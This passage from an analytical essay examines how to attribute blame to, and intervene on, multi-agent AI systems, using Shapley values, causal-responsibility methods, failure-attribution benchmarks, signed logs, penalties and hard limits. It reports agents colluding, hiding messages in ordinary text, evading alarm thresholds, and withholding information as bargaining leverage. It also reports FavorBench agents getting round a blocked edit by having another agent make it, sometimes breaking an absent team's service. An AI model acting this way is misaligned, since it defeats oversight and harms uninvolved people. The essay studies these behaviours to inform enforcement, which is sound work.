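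The obvious test is whether the harm would still have happened if a given agent had acted differently, which lawyers call the but-for test. Suppose three agents withhold all their tokens, so the pot holds 70 and fails. If any one of them had contributed, the pot would have held 80 and paid out 240, so each of the three was decisive. If four agents withhold, the pot holds 60 and also fails, but one more contribution would only bring it to 70, so under this test none of the four is to blame.

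If the intervener charges each withholder for the payout that its own contribution would have saved, three withholders pay 240 each, or 720 in total, for a lost payout of 300. Four withholders pay nothing, because no single contribution would have saved the payout. If all ten withhold, nobody pays either, and an agent that switched to contributing would lose its ten tokens for no benefit. Universal withholding is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the fine does not deter it.

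The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this. Start with everyone contributing, and let the withholders join in one at a time. Record how much the harm grows when each one joins, then average over every possible order of joining. For agent *i*, the result is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of withholders, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is its size, and *v*(*S*) is the harm that would have occurred if only that group had withheld. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *i*.

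A failed pot counts as a harm of 1. The pot fails when the third withholder joins, so with four withholders, an agent causes the failure only if exactly two of the other three join before it. There are three such pairs, each with a weight of 2! × 1! / 4! = 1/12, so each agent gets a quarter of the blame. With three withholders, each gets a third.

The shares always add up to the whole harm. If the intervener uses them to divide the lost payout of 300, four withholders pay 75 each and ten pay 30 each. When all ten withhold, any one of them could avoid paying 30 by contributing its ten tokens, so universal withholding is no longer an equilibrium.

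*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes the same problem within a language-model agent's run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. If an analyst varies one step and leaves the other bad, each step looks fully responsible. If the analyst instead lets the model redo the other step, each looks irrelevant. The Shapley value assigns half the responsibility to each step.

It measures causal contribution, though, and not fault. An agent with an urgent use for its tokens gets the same share as a free-rider.

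### The cost of the average

Four agents can form 16 groups, ten can form 1,024, and thirty can form more than a billion. In the pot game, a formula gives the harm for each group. In a system of language-model agents, the intervener would have to rerun the system several times for each group because the outputs vary.

The usual shortcut is to sample random orders, add the agents one by one in each order, and average the change each agent makes. With four withholders, the estimate of each agent's one-quarter share would typically be off by about 4 percentage points after 100 orders and 0.4 after 10,000. *Causal Agent Replay* pairs each random order with its reverse and avoids cutting an order short, since a late step may be pivotal.

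The analyst also has to decide what "without this agent" means. They could leave the agent's place empty or fill it with a well-behaved substitute, and either choice changes what every later agent reads. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that specifying which agents are removed or kept therefore doesn't fully define what the analyst is trying to measure.

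### Responsibility over many steps

Averaging over all orders also ignores the actual order of events. In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. The bottle would have broken even without her throw, so her throw is not a cause under the but-for test, and the Shapley value splits the blame equally between them. Most people would say that Suzy broke it. Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causation gives that answer by holding fixed some facts about what happened, in this case that Billy's rock never touched the bottle. Given that fact, the bottle would not have broken without Suzy's throw.

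*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) applies this kind of reasoning to agents that act repeatedly and each see only part of their environment. It adds a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each event depends on earlier events and on chance. An analyst can then replay a recorded run with one decision changed and the random factors held fixed.

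Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed giving each agent whose action is a cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make that action decisive. With four withholders, one other agent would have to contribute, so each scores a half. With ten, seven others would have to, so each scores an eighth. These scores can rank agents, but they can't be used as shares of a bill because they don't add up to 1. They total 2 in the first case and 1.25 in the second.

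Finding the causes takes a lot of computation. Ten agents that act for 20 rounds make 200 decisions, and there are over 1.3 million combinations of up to three decisions. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search to focus mainly on the more promising combinations. This still requires a causal model of the whole system. The owner of a closed system such as a warehouse might have one, but someone intervening in an open market usually won't.

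### Influence in the logs

If nobody can rerun the system, an intervener can look for signs of influence in its logs. The best-known test comes from the economist Clive Granger. It asks whether one agent's past behaviour helps to predict another's, beyond what the second agent's own past already predicts. For the prices of sellers A and B, the simplest version fits

*B*ₜ = *a* × *B*ₜ₋₁ + *b* × *A*ₜ₋₁ + error

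and checks whether *b* clearly differs from zero.

However, one agent's behaviour can predict another's without influencing it. Suppose both sellers use the same supplier, and A adjusts its price one hour after a change in cost while B takes two. A's price then predicts B's, even if B never looks at it. Idowu and colleagues warn that shared training data and similar architectures can similarly create false signs of coordination. The test can also miss real influence. A cartel member may keep the others in line by threatening a price war, but if nobody ever tests the threat, its price never moves and the logs contain no evidence of its influence. Scores that follow chains of influence, such as Alqithami's, are only as reliable as the evidence that each link is causal.

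Experiments give better evidence. Idowu and colleagues suggest replaying episodes under changed conditions and checking whether coordination continues when the auditor disrupts communication. A platform could also shift A's displayed price at random for short periods and see whether B's price follows.

### Finding the faulty step in a team

Researchers have measured attribution most carefully in teams of language-model agents that fail at a task. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the Who&When benchmark from 184 failed runs. Three experts marked the decisive error in each run as the earliest single step that passed the but-for test. The labelling took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15–30% of their first labels.

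The researchers then gave the logs to language models. The best prompting method for identifying agents named the right agent in 53.5% of cases, while the best method for identifying steps found the right step in only 14.2%.

Later methods organise the log before judging it. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, work backward from the visible failure in five stages:

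1. The method finds the step where the failure becomes visible, such as a wrong final answer.
2. A language model maps which steps used information from which earlier steps.
3. It traces the failure back along those links and marks where an error entered, spread or got corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress.
4. It picks up to four suspect steps.
5. It judges whether repairing each suspect would have saved the run, and names one as decisive.

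*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) has a model build a map of each run and then explore it. With Claude Opus 5 on the shorter logs, this raised step accuracy from 46.4% to 55.2%. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks how agents use the information they receive. In one run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy. Tracing the information alone would lead back to the program, which made no mistake. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on the internal activations of a language model reading the log.

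The table compares results on Who&When. The short logs have at most ten steps, and the long ones have up to 130.

| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Best of the three original Who&When prompting methods, correct answer hidden | 51.1% | 16.6% | 53.4% | 8.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
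| Bakish and colleagues | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | 66.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Jin and colleagues | – | 45.4% | – | 33.3% |

This is a large improvement on the original prompting methods, but an intervener that fined whichever agent the improved methods named would still fine the wrong one in more than a quarter of cases. Newer models may do better with simple prompts. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report that Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of long logs and Opus 4.8 found the right step in 39.3%, though these percentages seem to come from only 28 logs. Bakish and colleagues tested Opus 5 with simple prompts on all 58 long logs, and it named the right agent in at most 58.6% of them and the right step in at most 25.9%.

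Methods score much higher when researchers plant the errors themselves, probably because a planted error stands out in an otherwise sound run. Jin and colleagues reached 91.4% step accuracy on a benchmark of planted errors, after training on part of it. When the method of Guo and colleagues flagged a decision for misusing its source, that decision was the decisive error 59.5% of the time in one planted set, but only 11.9% of the time in natural failures. Results on planted errors are therefore a poor guide to how well an intervener would do in a live system.

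Failures are easier to attribute when the records include what each agent read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures with records of everything each agent read and wrote. In tests where a model was also given the task's correct answer, it identified the step responsible for the failure 30% of the time with the full record and 17% with outputs alone. Rerunning the suspect steps raised accuracy to 33%.

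Some of the remaining error comes from ambiguity in the question. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. The Who&When definition assigns the failure to the first agent, because correcting its step would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run was still recoverable until the checker missed the invented fact. Both answers are reasonable, and more data wouldn't settle which is right.

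*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts independently marked faulty steps in 289 runs. All three marked only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, and 56.1% were marked by a single expert. The paper concludes that low benchmark scores largely reflect the demand for one right answer. Developers can still try several possible causes in turn, but fines are harder to justify because an accused owner could often find an expert to disagree. Requiring unanimous findings would limit fines to about one in six marked steps.

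Even these results come from teams of agents working on a shared task, where there is usually a mistake to find. Colluding sellers may each follow their instructions perfectly, so there may be no such mistake.

### Copies, new names and several owners

In an open system, owners can change how blame is divided by changing their agents. Suppose three agents withhold ten tokens each, so that each bears a third of the blame. One owner then replaces its agent with two copies that hold five tokens each. The group still withholds 30 tokens and the pot still fails. If only one copy had contributed, the pot would have held 75 tokens and still failed, so neither copy is to blame under the but-for test. Each copy's Shapley share is a twelfth, so the owner's total falls from a third to a sixth.

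*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) treats a similar property as an advantage when sharing out credit, because an agent that duplicates another's work earns almost nothing extra. When blame is being shared out, the dilution helps the offender. An intervener that knew both copies had the same owner could count them as one agent and restore the original third.

An agent that changes its name can escape graduated sanctions, and it also divides the evidence against it. If it takes a new identity every week, a month of evidence looks like weak evidence against four different agents.

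When agents have several owners, each owner may hold only its own part of the log, and some will refuse to share it for commercial or privacy reasons. Nobody can then rerun the whole system to test a suspected cause. It may also be unclear whom to hold responsible. If two firms' agents start colluding because both run on the same model, the cause may lie in how the developer trained that model, which neither firm controls.

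### What identities and signed logs can fix

Defenders of penalties can reply that these are problems of record-keeping. A platform could require every agent to register under an accountable owner and sign each message and action with a cryptographic key. If each log entry also included a fingerprint of the previous entry, nobody could alter or delete one unnoticed. Idowu and colleagues say such a log should hold messages with their times and routes, actions such as bids and prices, and every use of shared memory.

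This would let the intervener group copies by owner, carry a record over from one version to the next, and show an owner exactly what its agent did. Idowu and colleagues also propose giving agents changing pseudonyms so that they can't form stable cartels. A platform can do both if it hides identities from the agents and keeps a private register, but outsiders then have to trust the platform's account of who did what.

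An owner can also register agents through front companies, and a thief can sign with a stolen key. Agents can communicate outside the logged channels or hide messages in ordinary text. Even a perfect record of what happened doesn't show what would have happened otherwise, which both the but-for test and the Shapley value require.

Collective harm is hardest to assign when each agent's actions are harmless on their own. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a minute, and 200 assistants with different owners send six requests a minute each. The service is overloaded, but it would still be overloaded without any one of them. Signed logs would identify all 200 senders, and the Shapley value would give each half a percent of the blame, yet none of them did anything unusual. Capping each assistant at five requests a minute would end the overload without requiring anyone to decide which assistants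 were to blame.

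## Do penalties change behaviour, or only hard limits?

Capping the assistants' requests ends the overload, but also stops some requests worth more than the harm they would cause. A charge per request would let owners with urgent work keep sending. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out whether a regulator should choose a cap or a charge when it doesn't know what it costs firms to comply.

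Suppose an intervener wants agents to cut their requests. Each further cut costs the agents *c* more than the one before and prevents *b* less harm than the one before. The intervener knows both slopes, but the agents' costs may be higher or lower than it expects, with variance σ². On average, a charge then produces more welfare than a cap by

σ² × (*c* − *b*) / (2*c*²)

The charge is better if *b* is smaller than *c*, meaning harm rises gently as requests increase, and the cap is better if harm rises steeply enough that *b* is larger. If the costs are known, σ² is zero and the choice makes no difference, because the intervener can calculate the charge that leads to any given number of cuts. Uncertainty about the harm causes the same loss under both methods, so it doesn't affect the choice unless it is related to the costs.

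For example, the intervener might expect the next cut to cost 10, plus 2 for every cut already made. The true cost is either 4 higher or 4 lower, with equal probability. The intervener can require ten cuts, or it can charge 30 per request, which it expects to produce ten cuts.

| Harm | True costs | Best number of cuts | Cuts under the charge | Cuts under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle (*b* = 1) | High | 8.7 | 8 | 10 |
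| Gentle (*b* = 1) | Low | 11.3 | 12 | 10 |
| Steep (*b* = 6) | High | 9.5 | 8 | 10 |
| Steep (*b* = 6) | Low | 10.5 | 12 | 10 |

When harm is gentle, the charge brings the agents close to the best number of cuts. The average loss, compared with the best outcome, is 0.67 under the charge and 2.67 under the cap. When harm is steep, the agents respond to the charge in the same way but miss the best number by more, and the average loss is 9 under the charge and 1 under the cap. The pot that fails below 80 tokens is an extreme case of steep harm.

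The formula assumes that agents make every cut that costs them less than the charge. If they ignored the charge and cut nothing, the average loss in the gentle case would rise from 0.67 to about 153. Before comparing slopes, an intervener therefore needs to know whether its agents respond to penalties at all.

### One system that uses every lever

Alqithami's accountability framework combines penalties with hard limits. It patches repeat offenders, throttles the links of suspected colluders, and freezes learning after repeated alarms. The alarm threshold adjusts itself to keep false alarms near a chosen rate, such as 5%, and each penalty lasts 25 steps. The patch is a small added neural network that blocks actions that would violate the norm, and it loads in about 12 milliseconds. Throttling cuts a link's weight by a fraction equal to the product of the two agents' total responsibility scores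 over the last 25 steps, so totals of 0.5 and 0.4 would cut it by 20%. During a freeze, agents keep acting on their existing policies.

The responsibility score weights a chain of influence with *m* links by 0.8 to the power *m*, and an agent's score is its share of the total weight. Suppose agent A's action leads to a violation through one chain of one link, and agent B's through two chains of three links each. A scores 0.8 / (0.8 + 2 × 0.512), or 44%, and B scores 56%. An agent can therefore get most of the blame through indirect influence.

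*Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025) first tested the idea on 10 or 50 simulated agents that shared a resource. The simulations varied the penalty for hoarding, how much the agents could see, and whether the system also redistributed resources. Eight pairs of settings in the results differ only in redistribution. Redistribution lowered inequality in five of the eight pairs, including all four with 50 agents, and raised the average reward in three.

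In eight comparisons from the same results, raising the penalty from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered inequality only twice and raised the average reward four times. The results also vary widely. In one pair of settings with 50 agents, the average reward was 240 with redistribution and 4 without it. Alqithami concludes that the interventions prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in over 90% of the settings tested. But the published results include no counts of violations and no setting without penalties, so they can't support the 90% figure.

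The later version is much larger, with 87,480 runs across 324 settings, and compares the same learning agents with and without the framework. The framework reduced violations in 96% of settings, by a median of 11.9%, and the median change in welfare was a gain of 0.4%. In some runs, 5% or 10% of the agents turned hostile after step 200, and the alarm went off a median of 71 steps later. By then, the 25-step window for assigning responsibility no longer covers the start of the attack, so the framework can identify only attackers that are still active. The attackers in these simulations did stay active, and with 10% of agents hostile, the top-ranked agent was a real attacker 97% of the time.

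### Penalties that changed nothing

Testing a system with some of its parts removed, called an ablation, can show which parts produced the improvement. Alqithami ran an ablation on a game where agents request shares of a limited resource. A violation is a granted request above a set size. The table gives the violation rate for three group sizes.

| Condition | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
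|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.520 | 0.754 | 0.706 |
| Penalties only | 0.520 | 0.754 | 0.708 |
| Patches only | 0.411 | 0.627 | 0.630 |
| Penalties and patches | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.634 |
| Fixed clamp on large requests | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the ablation, penalties had no visible effect, either alone or added to patches. This contradicts Alqithami's claims that local penalties suffice for global goals and that penalties proportional to responsibility are enough to limit violations. In discussing the ablation, Alqithami credits patching with most of the reduction. The ablation doesn't test throttled links or the freeze separately, so their individual effects are unknown.

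The clamp did better than the whole framework on every measure. With 50 agents, welfare was 2.600 under the clamp, 2.475 under the framework and 2.449 with no intervention. The Gini index of what agents received was 0.103 under the clamp, 0.156 under the framework and 0.141 with no intervention, so the clamp reduced inequality and the framework slightly increased it.

The welfare figures, however, add little to the violation rates. In every condition, welfare equals a fixed amount minus 0.2 times the violation rate, and 0.2 is a fine that the game charges for each violation. The apparent gain in welfare is therefore just the fines that agents no longer pay. If somebody else received those fines, welfare would be the same in all conditions. The agents with "no intervention" already faced this fine and still had a violation rate of 0.754.

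The clamp never fails because a program can recognise a violation from the size of a single request. Where that is possible, an intervener doesn't need alarms or responsibility scores. But a program couldn't detect a cartel or an alliance in a queue from a single request. A charge should also do better than a cap when an agent has an urgent reason to take a large share, but that situation never arises in this game.

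Why did the penalties fail? They may have been too small to outweigh the gain from a large request. Slow learning is another likely reason. Consider an agent that violates the norm with probability *p*, gains 1 each time, and loses 2 for it while a penalty is in force. Suppose it learns by gradient ascent on its log-odds of violating, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), with a step size of 0.01. On average, each step under the penalty changes the log-odds by

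0.01 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − 2)

If *p* starts at 75%, a penalty lasting 25 steps lowers it to about 74%, and the agent drifts back once the penalty ends. Reducing *p* to 50% would take about 490 steps of uninterrupted penalties. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments by Baumann and colleagues, where payments did change behaviour, the intervener was active for 4,000 rounds. A patch, by contrast, blocks the next violation regardless of what the agent has learned.

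In the same study, Alqithami also trained agents with a standard method that penalises violations throughout learning, and these longer-lasting penalties did somewhat better. In the resource game with 50 agents, the violation rate barely changed, from 0.754 to 0.752. In a pot game of the same size, where a violation means contributing too little, the rate fell from 0.311 to 0.294. The framework reduced it to 0.268, and the clamp again reduced it to zero.

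The framework's advantage also shrinks in larger groups. In the resource game with 500 agents, it reduced violations by only 1.5%, or by 4.1% when some agents were hostile.

### Does the guarantee hold?

Alqithami also gives a proof that penalties keep violations below a ceiling, called the bounded-compromise theorem. Let α be the long-run rate of false alarms, *H* the number of steps that a penalty lasts, λ the penalty per step and *g* the most an attacker can gain per step. If λ*H* is greater than *g*, the theorem states that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

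η = α*H* / (λ*H* − *g*)

With α at 0.05, *H* at 25, *g* at 1 and λ at 0.54, the ceiling is 10%.

The proof doesn't cover harm that raises no alarm. It assumes that violations don't accumulate between penalties, but the framework doesn't ensure this, because an agent that never triggers an alarm is never penalised. Alqithami's own list of threats includes attackers that know the alarm thresholds and stay just below them. The formula also implies, absurdly, that an alarm that never sounded would guarantee that no violations occurred, because a lower α gives a lower ceiling.

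The condition on the penalty is also too weak, because it compares the penalty over a whole window with the attacker's gain from a single step. If λ is 0.1 and the other numbers stay the same, the condition holds and the ceiling is 83%. But the attacker gains 1 from each violation and loses at most 0.1, so it gains most by violating the norm at every step. Deterring it would require a penalty above 1 per step, or more if other agents share the blame, because the penalty is multiplied by the responsibility score.

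There is an algebra mistake in the last part, which gives the smallest penalty that achieves a chosen ceiling. Alqithami states it as (*g* + α*H*) / (*H*η), but solving the formula above for λ gives

λ = *g*/*H* + α/η

For a ceiling of 10%, the correct penalty is 0.54, but the stated one is 0.9. The error is on the cautious side, because the stated penalty is larger than the formula requires for any ceiling below 100%. In this case, it would still penalise agents two-thirds more than necessary, including any that the system had wrongly identified.

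An intervener therefore shouldn't rely on this theorem when choosing a penalty. A sound version would need to include the chance that a violation triggers an alarm and that the alarm identifies the right agent.

### When a penalty is text

A language-model agent can respond to a penalty it has only read about. In Malenfant's tests, some recent models switched their choice almost exactly at the stated price that made switching worthwhile, while others barely reacted. The enforced rulebook in *Institutional AI* reduced collusion, though its notices contained advice as well as fines.

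FavorBench, a benchmark from *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), helps to separate the effect of a penalty from the effect of the information that comes with it. Two agents, Alice and Bob, work on separate tasks in a shared code repository. Alice needs a change to a file that Bob owns. The platform stops her from editing it, and under the rules she should ask a reviewer. When the reviewer is unavailable, Bob can still edit his own file for her, which the researchers call a favour. Nobody tells Bob to help, and he gets no reward for it.

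Across four models, favours occurred in 58.8% of runs. In some tasks, the obvious edit would break a service belonging to a team with no agent present, but a safe edit would work equally well. On these tasks, 43.7% of favours did harm. Models varied a lot, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost always found the safe edit.

The researchers then tried three ways to reduce the harm, using only GPT-6 Luna and tasks with traps. Agents normally earned 10 points for every test their own work passed. Under the penalty, both agents also lost 10 points for each of the absent teams' tests that failed, and they saw a record of past penalties before each task. The other two methods gave feedback without taking points away. Raw feedback listed the failed tests and the files responsible, and causal feedback also identified the change that caused each failure.

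| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Tasks with a harmful favour | Alice's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% | 77.5% |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% | 70.5% |
| Raw feedback | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% | 83.0% |
| Causal feedback | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% | 83.5% |

The penalty halved the harm, a much better result than penalties achieved on Alqithami's learning agents. It also didn't require identifying which agent had made the edit, because both lost points either way. But causal feedback reduced harm by almost as much without any penalty, and Alice completed more of her tasks. The agents could also see from the record of past penalties that they had broken something, so much of the penalty's effect may have come from that information.

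Choudhury and colleagues compared matched tasks with and without the penalty. In one task without the penalty, the owner of a file raised a limit for every service that used the file, but with the penalty, the owner created a separate limit for the service that needed one. In another task, the penalty stopped a harmless edit, because the owner endorsed the change but left it for the absent reviewer to make. Penalties can therefore discourage useful as well as harmful behaviour, even in agents that understand the rule.

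### Paying agents to share

Payments can also work through the text that describes them. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten agents tasks that needed information held by other agents, and instructed every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. Sharing information cost an agent nothing and earned it nothing, because its own revenue came only from tasks it completed.

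Many agents still withheld information. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as a simple program that always asked, shared and submitted. In 39% of its private notes, it reasoned about withholding information or using it as leverage. The researchers then tried a bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of what a completed task earned. In a separate test, they told the agents the best policy, which was to request everything they needed, send what others asked for, and submit immediately.

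| Model | Tasks completed, no intervention | Change with bonus | Change with explicit steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | +191% | +83% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79 | +75% | +99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | +47% | +78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | −5% | +6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | +1% | +2% |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, but explicit steps helped the other seven models tested more than the bonus did. All the models date from 2025 and each condition had only five runs, but the pattern is similar to the one in FavorBench. Telling an agent exactly what to do, or what its last action broke, can be at least as effective as changing its payoff. Changing the payoff seems most useful for an agent like o3, which understood the goal but treated information as something to bargain with.

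### Punishment by other agents

Penalties have worked much less well when language-model agents impose them on each other. Teo added a punishment stage to the ten-round pot game with Qwen 2.5 models. After seeing the others' contributions, each player could anonymously spend one token to take three from another player. In experiments with people, this option raises final-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20, but it lowered the models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

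One reason is that in three of the six model sizes tested, agents that contributed more received more punishment, which gives agents a reason to contribute less. For two of these sizes, the pattern was already strong in the first round, so it can't have been revenge for earlier punishment. The largest model did punish low contributors, but its contributions still fell slightly, from 8.01 to 7.50 tokens. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

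The models are small and old, and Teo cautions that the choice of targets varied with the wording. The program also counted any answer it couldn't read as a decision not to punish. The results therefore don't show how a recent model would respond to a fine from a reliable central body, but they do give a reason not to leave punishment to the agents.

Agents that reason better don't necessarily cooperate more when they can penalise one another. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues in which agents could pay to sanction one another. Ordinary language models sustained contributions of 69–94%, while reasoning models sustained 27–63% and explicitly reasoned their way to free-riding.

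A central punisher can avoid some of these problems, but it can't take more than an agent has. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) describes a game in which a leader may fine the other members, but only up to their current balance. An agent with nothing left can withhold without being fined further. A suspension or a blocked action would still constrain it.

### Learning a rule and reading it

An agent that reads a rule can respond before it incurs a penalty, whereas a slow learner may have to incur it many times. For this to work, the agent must have the rule in front of it when it acts, which is why FavorBench showed the penalty record before every task. The agent must also understand how its action causes the harm, and put enough weight on the stated points or money to give up something else for them. It may not do so if training has given it a stronger tendency to help, to bargain or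 to finish its task. An intervener can check this by announcing a penalty on low-risk tasks and measuring what changes. Where a single violation could do lasting damage, the intervener should set a hard limit before running that test.

### Limits that agents can get round

Hard limits can also fail if agents can get the same result another way. In FavorBench, the platform always prevented Alice from editing Bob's file, but she still got the edit when Bob made it for her, without any agent breaching an access control.

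Choudhury and colleagues tested several ways to close this route, again with GPT-6 Luna but on a mix of tasks with and without traps. Before any of these were applied, favours occurred in 86% of tasks.

| Change | Tasks with a favour |
|---|---|
| Rule: ask only the reviewer for changes to others' files | 61% |
| Rule: make no change that your own task doesn't need | 0% |
| No shared message channel | 20% |
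| Bob gets 8 turns per task instead of 15 | 43% |
| Bob gets 4 turns per task | 0% |
| Bob gets 4 turns and an instruction to help | 87% |

The rule about asking the reviewer failed because it restricted Alice rather than Bob. Alice obeyed it and stopped asking Bob directly, but he saw her requests to the reviewer in the shared channel and made the edits anyway. The share of favours that did harm stayed at 44%. Removing the channel, a hard limit, stopped most favours, but Alice could still message Bob privately, and a third of the remaining favours on tasks with traps did harm.

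The FavorBench rule against unnecessary changes ended favours completely without a penalty or a block, whereas the written ban on collusion in *Institutional AI* had little effect on average. This is likely because the firms had to give up profit to obey, while Bob gave up nothing. The FavorBench rule also specified the exact action to avoid. A clear instruction may therefore be enough unless an agent has a strong incentive to break it, in which case penalties or limits matter more.

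With only four turns, Bob had little time to spare and did no favours as long as he put his own task first. Once the researchers told him to help, he did favours again in 87% of tasks. A cap on a general resource such as turns or computing time reduces harmful activity only if the agent gives that activity low priority.

Under the rule that ended favours, Alice completed none of her tasks, because the reviewer was unavailable and she had no other permitted way to get the change. In a smaller test where the reviewer was always available, the agents did no favours and Alice completed 93% of her tasks. Keeping the reviewer available therefore did more good than any of the penalties or limits, because the agents had been working around its absence.

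## What does intervention cost in output, fairness and privacy?

The FavorBench rule that ended favours also left Alice unable to finish any of her tasks. Most interventions stop some useful activity along with the harm, use money and computing time, and sometimes burden agents that did nothing wrong.

### Weights and floors

One way to decide is to give each goal a weight and add them up. If *W* is welfare, *m* is what the worst-off agent gets and *w* is the weight on protecting that agent, the intervener maximises

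*W* + *w* × *m*

The alternative is to maximise *W* subject to a floor, a level that *m* may not fall below. Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain in output can justify any loss to the worst-off agent. Under a floor it can't. (The planner in *The AI Economist*, which multiplied equality by productivity, could also trade one for the other.)

The ten-agent game with one urgent agent has three outcomes that separate these approaches.

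| Outcome | Urgent agent | Each other agent | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| It withholds freely | 67 | 27 | 310 |
| It withholds, pays 27 and the others get compensation | 40 | 30 | 310 |
| Everyone has to contribute | 30 | 30 | 300 |

If the intervener wants only the highest total, it has no reason to compensate anybody, because free withholding and compensated withholding tie at 310. If it wants only the best result for the worst-off agent, compensated withholding ties with forced contribution at 30, so it has no reason to let the urgent agent keep its tokens, even though doing so would leave that agent 10 better off and nobody worse off. If it wants the highest total that leaves every agent with at least 30, it chooses compensated withholding.

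Compensation isn't always possible, because the intervener may be unable to collect the charge. Without compensation, free withholding gives the highest total welfare, while the worst-off rule and the floor both lead to forced contribution, so applying the floor reduces total welfare by 10.

Suppose the urgent agent may withhold some of its tokens without compensating the others. Each withheld token adds 1 to welfare and takes 0.3 from every other agent. Raising the floor that protects them by 1 therefore means withholding 3.33 fewer tokens, which lowers welfare by 3.33. Economists call this welfare loss per unit the multiplier on the floor. When compensation is available, the multiplier is zero for any floor up to 30. A high multiplier is a reason to look for a safeguard that reduces welfare less before giving up on the floor.

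In this example, changing the weight *w* in a weighted sum gives an intervener little control over how many tokens the agent withholds. The best choice is to let the agent withhold all ten tokens if *w* is below 3.33 and none if it is above. At exactly 3.33, every choice ties. An intervener that wanted the others to get at least 28.5 could instead set that floor directly and allow five withheld tokens, for a welfare of 305.

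Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper on training neural networks, point out that in some problems no weight works. Suppose that allowing exactly five tokens costs the intervener 1 to administer, so that welfare is 304. No weight makes this the best option, because it beats free withholding only if the weight is above 4 and beats forced contribution only if the weight is below 2.67.

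Their other objection to fixed weights concerns accountability. A floor is a claim that anyone can check, and lowering it is a visible change of policy. Lowering a weight relaxes the requirement just as surely, but can pass for routine tuning. They recommend letting the weight adjust itself:

*w* ← max(0, *w* + *η* × (floor − *m*))

Here *η* is a step size. The weight rises while the worst-off agent is below the floor and falls while that agent is above it. With a floor of 30, a step size of 0.5 and the others at 27, the weight would pass 3.33 in the third round. A live intervener could use the same method, although late measurements of *m* would make the weight overshoot.

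Ramirez and colleagues accept that weights suit negotiable goals, and that a network can meet a requirement on its training data but miss it on new data. A floor can also be impossible to meet. In this game, total welfare never exceeds 310, so no intervention can give all ten agents more than 31 each. On balance, I would favour floors for harms that no gain elsewhere should offset, and weights for the rest.

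### When more cooperation means less welfare

Both approaches need a measure of output. The share of agents that cooperate is easy to count but can mislead, as Han, Duong and Perc (2024) showed in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*. They used evolutionary game theory, in which agents tend to copy others that earn more, to study rewards and punishments from an institution and from the agents themselves. They found that incentives could bring about high cooperation while lowering welfare.

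*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) has a later model of the same kind, in which the arithmetic is easiest to follow. Agents meet in pairs. A cooperator gives up 1 so that its partner gains 2, and a defector does nothing. In a population of 100, an agent's payoff is about 1.02 higher if it defects, whatever the others do, so an institution has to raise each cooperator's payoff by slightly more than that. Part of what the institution spends may never reach the agents.

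| Share of spending that reaches agents | Spending per cooperator | Welfare if all 100 cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.02 | 100 |
| 80% | 1.28 | 74 |
| 50% | 2.04 | −2 |
| 40% | 2.55 | −53 |

Welfare is 0 if everyone defects, so at 40% the institution can raise cooperation from 0% to 100% and still lower welfare by 53.

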